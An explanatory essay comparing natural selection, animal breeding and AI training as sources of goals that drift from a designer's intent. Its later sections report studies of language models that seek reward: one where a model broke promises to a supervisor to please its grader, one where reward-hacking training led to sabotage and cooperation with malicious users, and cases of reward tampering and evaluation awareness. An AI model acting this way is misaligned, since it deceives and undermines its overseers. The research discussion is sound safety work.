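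Suppose that a fault adds 1 to v during training. The loss jumps, and gradient descent brings it back to zero by lowering both weights by 0.5, to −0.3 and 1.3. The process has recovered from the disturbance, as a goal-directed process should. But a blue door now scores −0.3 and a red wall scores 1.3, so the model prefers red things more strongly than before. Feedback controls the sum of the weights, because only the sum affects the loss on red doors. The model's choice between blue doors and red walls depends on the difference between the weights, which no update changes.

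So feedback corrects the process toward lower loss on the data it uses, but it does not follow that the model adopts low loss as its own goal. The two-weight model does not represent the loss at all. A more capable model might learn what its loss is and try to lower it, but feedback in training would not establish that it does.

Low loss may also differ from what the developers want. Suppose that a sentence about a historical event ends with a popular mistake in 70% of a language model's training texts and with the truth in the other 30%. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the words that actually came next. If the model gives the truth a probability of 0.9, its average loss on this sentence is:

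−0.7 × ln 0.1 − 0.3 × ln 0.9 ≈ 1.64

If the model assigns the truth a probability of only 0.3, its average loss is about 0.61, the lowest possible. Gradient descent therefore pushes the model away from the truth, and does so again if something disturbs the weights. The process has a definite goal, but it differs from the developers' goal. More reliable feedback would make the problem worse.

### Is the AI case clearer without evolution?

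A pessimist can use the same split verdict in the other direction.

1. A claim that an agent missed its target is clearest when the target is definite.
2. Nobody can say exactly what target humans had, whereas a training program computes the loss.
3. Trained models can pursue things other than low loss.
4. So AI training is the clearer case, and a pessimist who gives up the comparison with evolution loses only an illustration.

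This is also a reconstruction. The closest match in the literature is peralice, who substitutes a loss function for evolution's goal and prefers direct evidence from trained models.

The pessimist is right that people can use a program to settle some questions about AI that nobody can settle about humans. If developers programmed a reward of 1 for reaching a door, they can apply that rule in any maze and count how often the agent earns the reward. People who disagree about whether sperm banks show a failure of human evolution have no such rule to apply.

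But the target is not always definite in the cases that matter. The two-weight model learned from labelled examples, none of which gives a correct score for a red wall. The developers can say the score should be 0, but that answer comes from their intention, not from the loss. Calculating an error during training does not make an intention such as "be helpful without doing harm" any more precise. The pessimist's argument is clearest when it is about the loss, but the fear of catastrophe is mostly about a conflict with what people intended.

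The pessimist's loss also depends on what evolution was meant to show. If it was meant to show only that a process can favour one thing and produce agents that want another, an example from AI can replace it. But Yudkowsky also relies on human evolution as the only observed origin of general intelligence. A pessimist who drops the human case loses that evidence and has to find out from trained models how often they acquire unintended goals, since showing that they can does not show that they usually will.

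### Does the method of correction matter?

The neutral inference is that the split changes little:

1. A mismatch can arise when a process keeps changes because of their effects, different motives have the same effects, and conditions later change.
2. None of this requires the process to measure its distance from a goal, and none of it ceases to apply when the process does.
3. So whether the process is goal-directed makes little difference to whether a mismatch can arise.

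Gao's argument about abstract drives and TekhneMakre's idea of selection-misalignment are versions of this, and both apply whether or not the process has a goal. Neither author started by assuming that gradient descent has a goal and natural selection lacks one, so applying their work to that case is a reconstruction.

One way to test the inference is to train the same network by a different method. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a simple form of "neuroevolution", which trains a network through random mutations:

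1. Calculate the network's loss.
2. Add a small random number to every weight.
3. Keep the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by an amount D, keep the change with probability e^(−βD), where β sets how strict the rule is.
4. Repeat.

Nothing in this procedure calculates a slope. Yet when the mutations are very small, the average change in a weight is:

average change = −(βσ²/2) × (slope of the loss at that weight)

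Here σ is the typical size of a mutation. This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2.

A simplified case with one weight shows why. Suppose the slope is 2, β is 5, and each mutation moves the weight up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. A downward move lowers the loss, so the procedure always keeps it. An upward move raises the loss by 0.02, so the procedure keeps it with a probability of e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. The average movement is:

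½ × (−0.01) + ½ × 0.905 × 0.01 ≈ −0.0005

The formula gives almost the same figure. If the slope doubles to 4, the average movement nearly doubles too. Each mutation moves the weight 20 times as far as this average, so one run looks much noisier than ordinary gradient descent, and the match appears in the average of many runs.

If the procedure never accepts a rise in the loss, the average movement still follows the slope, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues also saw the correspondence in simulations with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks. Their result covers one copy of a network with a fixed set of weights, not schemes in which a population of networks exchanges information or mutations change a network's structure.

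A derivation on LessWrong reaches a similar conclusion for a model of natural selection itself. It assumes that:

- fitness depends only on an organism's own genome, and the environment never changes
- the genome is a list of numbers of fixed length, and mutations are equally likely in every direction
- each mutation is vanishingly small
- each parent produces one exact copy and one mutant, and the fitter of the two is more likely to survive
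- organisms do not exchange genes.

A tiny mutation's effect on fitness depends on how closely its direction matches the steepest way up. Each mutation that veers to one side of that route is matched by an equally likely one that veers to the other side and has the same effect on fitness. The sideways movements therefore cancel out on average, and the population climbs by the steepest route. The author also sketches a version for a large population whose organisms do exchange genes, which requires every mutation either to spread to all the organisms or to die out.

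This last condition rules out speciation, in which a population splits into groups that no longer mix. A critic expected that a population of networks spread over even a tiny region would quickly split. The author agreed that speciation is one way evolution differs from gradient descent, but thought a model without it was the right one to compare with AI.

The critic also objected that the size of each step in the derivation varies with the steepness of the slope, whereas ordinary gradient descent multiplies the slope by a number that developers choose. The author replied that popular training methods such as Adam rescale their steps too. The critic answered that these methods differ in speed and in the solutions they find, which is why researchers keep inventing new ones. Whitelam and colleagues' probabilistic rule avoids this problem because it gives a constant step size, but nobody has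 shown that survival in nature follows that rule.

Both sides of this exchange accept that the equivalence fails for much of real evolution. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, an animal's fitness depends on what the others do, so there is no fixed slope for the population to climb. The critic added that the result is less surprising than it sounds, because in the simple set-up it assumes, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, and almost any method that makes small local changes will follow it.

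This removes the split between gradient descent and natural selection if goal-directedness is a matter of how something moves, since mutation and gradient descent behave alike under the stated conditions. But the split remains if goal-directedness requires corrections that depend on a measured error. Whitelam and colleagues adapted their proof from physicists' work on particles, and the first definition would seem to count a marble in thick syrup as goal-directed, because it also follows the slope.

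The neutral inference gains support either way. If we trained the two-weight model by mutation, again starting from 0 and 0.6, the weights would on average still settle at about 0.2 and 0.8, and the model would still prefer red walls to blue doors. Individual runs would differ, because a mutation that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the procedure always keeps it. Some runs would produce a model that seeks doors, and others one that seeks red things. Gradient descent gives a more predictable result because it calculates the slope, but this does not make the model want what the developers wanted.

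### What optimists can still say

The neutral inference concerns whether a mismatch can arise. Optimists have a better case when they argue that the mismatch will be small and short-lived, because developers can correct a model quickly and in great detail.

Whitelam and colleagues' formulas imply that gradient descent can be much faster than mutation and selection. Under the rule that never accepts a rise in the loss, an average mutation moves the network about 0.4σ down the slope, where σ is the standard deviation of the change to each weight. But a mutation that changes a million weights has a total length of about 1,000σ, so the average progress is only about 1/2,500 of that length. A gradient-descent step of the same length would go entirely downhill. The two methods can therefore follow the same average path while gradient descent gets much further along it in the same number of attempts.

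Gradient descent also acts on behaviour more directly than natural selection, which reaches it only through genes and a lifetime of learning. One LessWrong commenter called the looseness of this chain "slack" and argued that gradient descent has none by default, so developers who control the data can mould a model's reflexes and associations as they wish. That overstates their control, because they could not have moulded the two-weight model's preference for red by showing it more red doors. Another participant pointed out that developers often reintroduce a similar intermediate step by training a separate reward model on human judgements and using its scores to train the language model. The reward model then plays a role somewhat like that of the brain's inborn rewards.

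Developers can also change the loss or the data once they notice a problem. Suppose they add two examples to the red-door training, a blue door with a correct score of 1 and a red wall with a correct score of 0. The loss becomes:

(u + v − 1)² + (u − 1)² + v²

This is zero only when u = 1 and v = 0. The difference v − u, which no earlier update could change, now moves a fifth of the remaining distance towards −1 at every step. If it starts at 0.6, it reaches about −0.83 after ten steps, and the model strongly prefers blue doors to red walls.

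This is a real advantage over natural selection, but it comes from developers testing their models, not from the training process having a goal. Developers who trained by mutation could still add the same two examples, and the model would still learn from them, though more slowly. The optimist should therefore base the argument on how thoroughly developers look for such cases and how well they can correct them.

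### Will human fertility recover?

If natural selection corrected departures from reproduction, low human fertility would be a temporary error. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, writes that many evolutionary psychologists see low fertility as "adaptive lag", because 200 years is too short for human minds to adapt to abundant resources and efficient contraceptives. Calling it a lag suggests that low fertility may be temporary.

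Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, estimated how fast that could happen. United Nations forecasts assumed that fertility in countries that had already moved to small families would fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with an equation that breeders use:

change in fertility per generation = h² × (average family size per child − average family size per woman)

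The two averages differ because large families contain more children. Suppose three women have 0, 2 and 4 children. The average woman has 2 children, but four of the six children are in the largest family, so the average child comes from a family with (2 × 2 + 4 × 4) / 6, or about 3.33, children. The other quantity, h², is the heritability of fertility, the share of the variation in family size that comes from genetic differences. Collins and Page set it at 0.3. The gap between the two averages here is 1.33, so average fertility would rise by 0.3 × 1.33 = 0.4, to 2.4 in the next generation.

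| Forecast for 2095–2100 | Without heritable fertility | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman, world | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Children per woman, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| Children per woman, North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population in 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

In populations that have moved to small families, most estimates of the heritability of fertility fall between 0.2 and 0.4, but it seems to have been near zero before that change. Collins and Page suggest that contraception, or a new preference for fewer children, could have made genetic differences matter more. Contraception would then resemble the blue door in the maze. People who differ in how much they want children can now end up with very different numbers of them, so selection can act on that difference.

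Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, reached a more conditional result with a cultural model. As Colleran describes it, children take their preferences from their parents but can also copy their way of life from other people. At the start, 80% of the population would prefer a small family if they knew of that way of life, so once it appears, it spreads and fertility falls. People who still want large families then have more children, and their preference eventually dominates. But in a second version, where people have several preferences and new ways of life keep appearing, low fertility can persist.

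*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, a research note from 2022, attacks the idea that a rebound is inevitable. It divides women into a high-fertility type and a low-fertility type. If every child of a low-fertility mother stays low, the high type shrinks whenever

(daughters per high-fertility woman) × (share of them who remain high-fertility) < 1

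Suppose high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and 80% of those daughters take after their mothers. Then each high-fertility woman leaves only 0.96 high-fertility daughters, although she has more daughters than replacement requires. In the note's own example, low-fertility women also have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters switch to high fertility. The whole population still shrinks, by about 1.3% per generation in the long run. It would grow if 90% of high-fertility women's daughters took after their mothers.

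High-fertility groups may not keep having large families either. The note reports falling fertility in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, and in all 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education and type of settlement. It also argues that Collins and Page's model implies steadily rising fertility in every country that has completed the move to small families, and that this did not happen in developed countries over the previous half-century. Collins and Page's heritability figure may also be too high. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites a study of birth intervals that put the genetic share of the variation at about 0.15, which would halve the projected rise.

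The historical record gives little reason to expect fertility to rebound. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) measures how many children women born in a given year eventually have on average, which does not change when women merely postpone births. The blog post *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026) quotes the paper's count of 24 countries where this average fell below 1.9. Women born later did not average as many as 2.1 in any of them.

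Another blog post, *How Long Will Population Fall?*, asks why selection did not reverse the decline of the Greek and Roman empires if it is about to reverse the present one. A coauthor of Collins and Page replied there that whether fertility will rise above replacement is a fair question, but that anyone who predicts a permanent cultural decline has to explain how culture will keep outweighing an effect that accumulates. The record since the twentieth century covers only a few generations, so a faster cultural effect could be hiding a slow genetic one. But that record does not support a forecast that the genetic effect will soon outweigh the cultural one.

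A recovery in fertility would not show that natural selection passes the strict test. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, so children come from families that are, on average, exactly 1 child larger than the average woman's. The push from selection is therefore 0.3 children per generation whether women have one child on average or five, and it does not weaken as fertility approaches the replacement level.

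A recovery also wouldn't mean that people had come to want genetic fitness. Collins and Page list several traits that selection might favour, including a desire for children, conscientiousness and the ability to attract a partner. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* gives inherited differences in the ability to conceive only a minor role, and describes an inherited inclination to have children as the more commonly cited possibility. Someone with a strong inclination of this kind might want to raise six children but have no interest in donating sperm. Selection would have produced a proxy for fitness that worked better under modern conditions.

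### After training ends

If human fertility rebounded, it would do so without anyone arranging it, because people who have more children affect the next generation whether or not a demographer notices. In Collins and Page's model, fertility takes two generations, or about 60 years, to rise from 1.5 children per woman to 2.1. Selection is slow, but it continues for as long as people reproduce and differ in ways that their children inherit.

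Gradient descent corrects a model much faster, but only while developers run it. If they stop training the two-weight model when its weights are 0.2 and 0.8, then release it into mazes with blue doors, it will keep walking to red walls because its mistakes no longer change its weights. A language model can respond to instructions or corrections within a conversation, but that doesn't change its weights either. Once training ends, a model therefore lacks both the feedback that made gradient descent goal-directed and the slow pressure that might one day raise human fertility.

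Developers can resume training, and some keep updating their models with records of how people use them. But to correct a particular failure, they have to notice it, know what the model should have done and still be able to change the model. This is easy with the two-weight model, because anyone can see it walk into a wall. A failure that looked like success would give developers no reason to retrain.

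Fixed weights preserve good behaviour as well as bad. A model that learned to seek doors will not gradually start seeking red objects after its release, whereas a population of animals can lose a useful trait once selection stops maintaining it.

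## Do selection processes with a real goal produce agents that share it?

Animal breeders and AI developers have goals in the ordinary sense of the word. Breeding and training sometimes avoid the mismatch that arose in human evolution, but a goal behind a process isn't enough to keep its products from pursuing something else. People with the same goal can succeed or fail depending on which test they use.

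### Hens that share a cage

Egg farmers often keep several hens in one cage, where the birds can injure or kill one another by pecking, so many farmers trim the hens' beaks. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes an experiment that began in 1982 to breed White Leghorn hens that could live together. He housed each sire family (hens with the same father) in one cage, then kept or rejected the whole family. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper with the same main title, say the families were selected for survival and egg production.

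| Selected hens in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in a year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 living hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs in a year per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Longer lives account for most of the extra eggs. A hen that laid at the later rate but survived only 169 days would have produced about 169 × 0.68 = 115 eggs. By the sixth generation, selected hens in shared cages died at about the same rate as unselected hens in individual cages (9.1%). Muir was most surprised by how quickly survival improved, with most of the gain coming by the third generation. Because his unselected hens lived alone, the comparison can't rule out that better conditions in later years also prevented some deaths in the shared cages.

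A breeder who selects individual hens can get different results from one who selects whole cages. Suppose nine peaceful hens share a cage and lay 200 eggs each. A bully would lay 240 but reduce each cagemate's output by 20. In a cage with one bully, she lays 240 and the others lay 180 each, so a breeder who picks the best layer picks her. If her daughters take after her and fill a cage, each lays only 240 − 8 × 20 = 80 eggs, for a total of 720, compared with 1,800 in the peaceful cage. A breeder who compared whole cages would have kept the peaceful hens.

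Muir didn't breed a second line by individual output, so his experiment doesn't measure this effect. Ordinary poultry breeding offers a rough comparison. Maijala (1984), in *Importance of genetic progress and of selection experiments in poultry*, reported that breeding had raised hens' egg yields while their viability had declined or stayed the same. Maijala's figures don't show whether aggression was responsible.

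Both kinds of breeder want productive flocks, so their goals can't explain why one gets peaceful hens and the other may get bullies. The results differ because the number of eggs from a cage reflects the harm that hens do to one another, while the number from a single hen doesn't reflect the harm she does to others. Even Muir's hens did not come to share his goal. They have habits that help egg production in a shared cage, but no interest in egg production itself.

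Those habits may not carry over to other conditions. In *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments*, a poultry trade article from WATTAgNet, a specialist named O'Sullivan notes that hens that are very nervous of strangers can still have perfect feathers if they rarely meet strangers. A breeder who checked only feathers would miss the nervousness. Breeding companies therefore measure several traits and place related hens on different farms.

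### The Russian foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia, and his colleague Lyudmila Trut ran the experiment for decades. A researcher offered each young fox food and tried to stroke it. Some foxes fled or bit, while others tolerated the hand or approached it. The team bred the friendliest few in each generation and limited the animals' contact with people, so that differences in behaviour would come mainly from inheritance. Within a few decades, most of the pups sought people out, whined for attention and licked people's hands as dogs do.

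The foxes acquired almost exactly the disposition that the team selected for. They seem to like human company for its own sake, not just as a way to get food. But they don't share Belyaev's own goal, which was to learn how wild animals became domesticated. Similarly, a developer who wants a helpful AI system needs it to be helpful, but doesn't need it to share the developer's reasons for wanting that.

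Some of the tame foxes also had white patches, curly tails or floppy ears, and the experiment became famous as evidence that selection for tameness alone produces all these traits. In 2019 the biologist Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this account. Belyaev's foxes came from fur farms and descended from foxes farmed on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding them since the late nineteenth century. Tame foxes and foxes with white patches had lived there decades before the experiment began.

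This criticism undermines the claim that Belyaev started with wild animals, and much of the evidence that selecting for tameness also produced the other traits. It does less damage to the result about behaviour. The Siberian team also bred a second line, with the same farm ancestry, for aggression towards people, and those foxes became fiercer while the tame line became friendlier. The tame line may have changed so quickly because earlier breeders had left plenty of friendliness in the population for the team to select.

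### Would breeding for friendliness work on a cleverer animal?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2022 that breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape the systems they train. He imagined a programme that bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction. He tentatively concluded that these people would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour. He also thought that if the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme carefully, it might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

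A member of MIRI's staff, speaking for himself, answered with the example of tigers. Deer and other prey have trouble telling orange from green, so selection produced bright orange tigers that are hard for their prey to see but conspicuous to any animal with human colour vision. He argued that developers likewise shape only the traits of AI systems that they know how to test, and that other traits can vary freely. Even dog breeders, who start with a familiar animal, could not produce the flat faces of pugs and bulldogs without also producing breathing problems.

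A critic replied that this leaves out why neural networks generalise. Many rules can fit the same training examples, but gradient descent seems to favour simple ones, so the untested dimensions do not vary freely. Developers can also supply billions of examples of what they want, whereas nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English. The critic accepted that AI might be extremely dangerous, but thought pessimists had to explain why the simplest rule that fits the data would be bad. The MIRI staff member agreed that the preference for simplicity was real but doubted it was strong enough to rely on.

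The pugs are weaker evidence than the tigers because breeders could see that the dogs struggled to breathe and chose to keep breeding them. The result with the tigers, as with the hens and the foxes, depended on what the test could detect.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give a more general answer to examples like the foxes. Engineers have to align an AI system while it is too weak to resist changes to its goals, and the alignment then has to hold once the system is powerful enough to kill everyone. Fox breeders never face this problem, because a vicious fox can't take over the farm. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu quote this answer and reply that there is no sharp line between these two stages. Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, when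 people can still find problems and correct them. Their reply depends on the problems being visible at that stage.

### The coin at the end of the level

A 2022 experiment became the standard example of a trained agent that learned a proxy for its intended goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still play the game well, but it had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin.

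The reward matched the researchers' intention, but running to the right also earned it, just as seeking red things did in the maze with red doors. The failure became much less common when they moved the coin in a small percentage of the training levels. As with the hens, the remedy was a test that separated what the researchers wanted from what had happened to accompany it.

### Do models learn to please the grader?

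Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model can learn that a program, called the grader, is scoring its answers. A model that tries to satisfy the grader earns a high reward whichever answers the grader rewards. Researchers call such a model a reward-seeker. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in OpenAI's o3 model at several points during a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

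Reward-seeking is hard to observe, because a reward-seeker and a model that wants to help people act alike when the grader rewards helpful behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained each of two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other, they said the reverse. The documents never showed an AI system acting on these preferences, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

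The researchers then tested each copy about 300 times. In each test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

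The late version was very honest when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. It often made this choice explicitly in its reasoning. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a test where the model suffered bad consequences unless it falsified reports to regulators. The late versions also sided with the grader more than the early ones did on trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on average across 14 sets of tasks. The size of this trend varied between the sets.

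All the documents discussed honesty, which may explain why both copies of the early version broke fewer promises in the test after reading them. The results are also limited to a model partway through its development, not one that OpenAI released after safety training.

This mismatch differs in kind from the human one, because the late version of o3 moved towards the criterion itself rather than a proxy for it. Ancestral brains had no concept of fitness, whereas o3 can reason about its grader. Critics are therefore partly right that AI systems can learn an explicit criterion. But the model learned to follow the score, and the developers wanted honest help, so the mismatch is outer rather than inner.

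The effect does not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did not make Olmo side with the grader. Two model families are too few to show what caused the difference, but there is a candidate explanation.

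### Why one trait spreads and another doesn't

*Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, proposes that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more varied. Suppose a model has a different trick for each kind of task and uses it in 20% of its attempts at that task. Suppose it also reasons about the grader in 1% of all its attempts, and that both approaches raise the reward by the same amount. With ten kinds of task, each trick appears in 2% of all attempts, so training reinforces it twice as often as reasoning about the grader. With 100 kinds, each trick appears in only 0.2% of all attempts, so training reinforces reasoning about the grader five times as often, and that reasoning can overtake the tricks even though the model first used each trick far more often on its own task.

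Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a general method for measuring such pressures. The method separates the influences that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers checked it on several training set-ups. The paper also predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If the prediction is right, more varied training would stop the CoinRun agent from running to the right but may encourage a more capable model to study its grader.

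Some of this mathematics comes directly from evolutionary theory. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies Price's equation, in which the change in a trait depends on its covariance with fitness, to training, with reward in place of fitness. Suppose that a model sounds confident in half of its answers, and that 70% of the confident answers are correct, compared with 50% of the hesitant ones. If the reward depends only on correctness, its covariance with confidence is:

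0.5 × 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.05

This is positive, so training will make a confident tone more common, although nobody rewarded it. The researchers first tested the equation on a tiny model with a fixed list of possible answers, where they could calculate every term exactly. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, those that correlated negatively became less common, and the equation closely matched both changes. They then tested it on small language models.

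*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related formula to forecast how a language model's behaviour will change in reinforcement learning. For each batch of training, it gives:

gain in a behaviour's log-weight = constant × (share of attempts that show it) × (their average advantage)

The advantage is how much better an attempt scores than others at the same task, and a higher log-weight makes the behaviour more likely. With the constant set to 1, a behaviour that appears in 30% of attempts and has an advantage of 0.2 gains 0.06 in log-weight. One that appears in 1% of attempts and has an advantage of 2 gains only 0.02, so the better behaviour initially spreads more slowly. The developers estimated the constant from a single training run and used the formula to forecast improvements in reward and several kinds of misbehaviour. A forecast based only on the starting frequencies was less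 accurate, because some frequencies changed greatly.

These formulas contain no term for what the developers want. Their wishes affect the outcome through the reward, the choice of tasks and the model's initial behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about idealised agents that learn from experience how to settle conflicts between their objectives. When a process copies some agents and discards others, it keeps the ways of settling conflicts that the environment rewards, so the resulting agents behave well only if the environment rewards good conduct.

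### When training instils what the developers wanted

Part of the evidence for this comes from the controls in Højmark and colleagues' study. Before they tested o3, they trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. They then used invented documents to teach these models new facts about what each party wanted. On short programming tasks, every model followed the preferences of the party it had learned to please, including preferences that had not existed during its original training.

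In an early version of the test, the researchers taught the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership that European law favoured a certain style of code. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and it adopted the style, which the researchers had not anticipated. This made it harder to tell which party the model was following, so the later documents always set two parties against each other. The behaviour is what one would expect from a model that has learned to pursue a party's wishes and not just a list of approved habits. The training aimed directly at this disposition, which was a simple one.

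*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a less direct success. Researchers trained models on records of a game in which a familiar tool, a key, usually works, but a hammer is sometimes better. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for winning. In all six versions of the training, the models moved towards the better tool, whichever it was. They did so even though most of the winning games involved the key, which might have been expected to make them favour it, as the CoinRun agent came to favour the right-hand side. In one run, the model never tried the hammer in one type of situation, yet its probability of switching to the hammer there rose by 93 percentage points.

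That success depended on how often the hammer appeared in the original records. When 1 decision in 23 involved a switch to it, the models learned to switch in nine out of ten runs that compared attempts in small groups, and training closed 83% of the gap between the models and perfect play. When switches were much rarer, training strengthened the preference for the key and left the models worse than before. The researchers rewarded winning in both cases, but when switches were much rarer, the models didn't try the hammer often enough for training to reinforce it.

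Schoen and colleagues (2025), also from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to instil something closer to what developers want from a finished product. They taught o3 to read and reason about a set of principles against deceiving people and hiding its actions, then tested it in situations unlike those in training. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the cause is uncertain. Højmark and colleagues note that the training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders, so it may have behaved well partly because it suspected that someone was checking.

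Training that rewards one kind of bad behavior can also produce others that nobody intended. Monte MacDiarmid, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and Redwood Research, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, including of the code for the researchers' own paper. After safety training with ordinary chat prompts, it behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

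The same researchers found three remedies that did carry over. They could prevent the cheating, use more varied safety training, or tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the sabotage and other bad behaviour largely disappeared. The reward was the same with and without this instruction, so the reward alone did not determine what the model learned. One plausible explanation is that a model can learn to cheat with permission without becoming the kind of agent that cheats against people's wishes.

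Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that would lead a model to score as well as possible in training. Techniques such as inoculation prompting can let a model with an aligned motive score nearly as well. Without such techniques, training with loopholes favours models that exploit them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with different kinds of loophole, including one in which a model could tamper with its own reward. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

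### Does direct evidence outweigh the analogy?

Experiments like these provide direct evidence. In *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, peralice ranks even poor direct evidence above any comparison with evolution, and gives a failed prediction as an example. In 2015, peralice expected any AI capable of intelligent behaviour to have easily observable goals, because intelligence and goals go together in animals. Language models then learned to hold intelligent conversations with little sign of pursuing anything. Models that work through long tasks have since made this difference from animals less clear, but the comparison still led peralice to a wrong prediction.

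Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make the same case against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They write that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never appeared in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. The book's online supplement does list real cases of bad behaviour, such as a model that resorted to blackmail and another that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these cases are rare and the behaviour is recognisably human, whereas the book predicts alien motives.

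Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that this argument would make any good behaviour suspect. They compare it to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone, which nobody should believe without specific evidence. The comparison misses part of the objection, because nobody spent months adjusting the colleague's brain to produce that behaviour. But Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for evidence that could count against the theory. Højmark and colleagues' method provides some, because it can distinguish a model that is honest for the grader's sake from one that is honest anyway. The results counted against the late version of o3, and the same kind of test found no such change in Olmo.

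The harder problem is that the systems people fear most do not exist yet. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* compares AI researchers with biologists who study mice to learn about humans. Biologists can check their conclusions on humans, but AI researchers have no access to the dangerous future models that their present ones stand in for. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that the same motives will become more dangerous as models become more capable. A model whose only goal is a high score on its current task may be fairly easy to guard against now, but could pose an enormous risk if it were far more capable than people.

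More capable models may also be harder to test. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model that saw a conflict between a user and a grader treated it as a trap and sided with the user. This is one reason they put the information in documents the model learned from beforehand rather than in the test itself.

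These are good reasons to be cautious about evidence from today's models, but they don't restore the analogy. Humans differ from future models even more than present models do, because humans have different bodies, learn differently and have no developers. Any concern that present models are unrepresentative therefore applies to human evolution too. Researchers can at least test how far the evidence from models extends by using an earlier version to predict a later one before they train it. Beam's developers did this for several kinds of misbehaviour, but only within one method of training, and their formula works only if the behaviour is common enough to measure in the earlier version. A dangerous behaviour too rare to measure at that stage could still spread later if it earned a large enough reward.
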